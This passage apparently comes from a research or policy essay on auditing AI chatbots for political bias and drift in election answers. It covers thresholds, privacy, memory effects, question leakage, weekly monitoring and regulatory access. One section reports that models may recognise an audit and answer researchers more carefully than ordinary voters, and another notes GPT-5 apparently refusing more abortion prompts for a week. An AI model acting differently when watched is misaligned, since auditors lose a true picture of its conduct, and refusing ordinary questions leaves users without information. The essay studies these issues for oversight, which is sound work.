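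An average can also hide a few bad answers. The audit could set a separate limit on the share of answers that shift by a full point or more, after subtracting the share that shift that much between repeats of the same question. An assistant should fail if, more often than chance can explain, it recommends a candidate only to users of one party or omits a candidate when listing the ballot for some users.

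### Privacy in real accounts

Replies from a real account can mention an illness, a divorce or a church, and the researchers also have the person's survey answers about how they vote. Letting participants hide parts of the replies, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did, gives them some privacy. A stricter method would score the replies on the participant's own computer and send the researchers only the scores, but then nobody could recheck them.

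The audit can also change the account it is measuring. After several questions about the Texas Senate race, ChatGPT may save the user's interest in the race and use it in later answers, including answers to the audit's remaining questions. Randomising the order keeps this from favouring one setting. Deleting the test chats and any notes ChatGPT made from them once the audit is over keeps it from shaping what participants read before they vote.

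### Models that recognise a test

A new account that asks twenty polished election questions in a row doesn't resemble an ordinary voter. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models often assume a researcher is asking. If a model is more careful with researchers, an audit like this will understate the drift voters experience.

Auditors can ask the same question formally in an empty chat and casually after a request for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. If drift is larger in the casual version, the formal test understates it. Testing on real accounts also helps, because their histories are genuine even if the questions are written for the audit.

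Publishing the full list of audit questions helps other researchers repeat the audit, but it also lets developers train their assistants on those questions. Auditors could release half the questions and keep the other half secret until the next round, then compare the scores on the two halves.

### Repeating the audit

An audit's results apply only to the version of the product tested. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5's API in October 2025 and compared their results with those from an earlier benchmark, which had used the same prompts in August. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about the same ratio, although the API still listed the model under the same name.

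Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. Their AI Watchman project sends models the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more prompts about abortion, then returned to its earlier rate a week later. They don't claim that the debate caused the change, but without the weekly queries, nobody could have detected it afterwards.

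Other monitors already follow elections. Cen and colleagues made their 2024 data public, and *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes MIT's LLM Election Observatory, a dashboard that tracked chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms in real time. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites the observatory as an example of an audit that doesn't consider how people use chatbots. Adding a few fixed sets of notes would partly address that criticism.

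Monitoring only the average answer would miss some changes. Timoneda found that between two versions of Grok, the treatment of liberal and conservative users changed while the average position stayed flat. A weekly check of 100 independent pairs has 80% power to detect a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations, but detecting a shift of 0.10 with the same power takes eight weeks of data. A practical schedule would combine a small weekly check with a full audit before each major election and after any large change to the model or its memory.

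### Who could require access

Outsiders can run most of this protocol without permission, but they can't see which notes the model received or compare millions of users. Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of research on social media that researchers can't rely on companies to provide such data voluntarily.

The European Union has the strongest existing power to support such audits. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can require designated very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks, including risks to elections. Whether this covers an assistant depends on whether the assistant or the platform it belongs to is designated. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), written partly by members of the research group AI Forensics, examines how auditors could study chatbots' handling of election questions in light of this law and the AI Act. In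 the United States, federal agencies could use their purchasing power to ask suppliers for the results of bias tests run with memory on. State legislatures could require companies to provide the same results for consumer products, although companies might challenge such a law on free-speech grounds.

Companies could give auditors access without handing over private chats. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* proposes that companies share anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones with the same overall mix of traits. Kirgis and colleagues want a test interface that behaves as much like the chat product as possible. If that interface included the product's memory system, an approved auditor could load invented notes, ask about a Senate race and see which notes the model received, without opening any real user's account.
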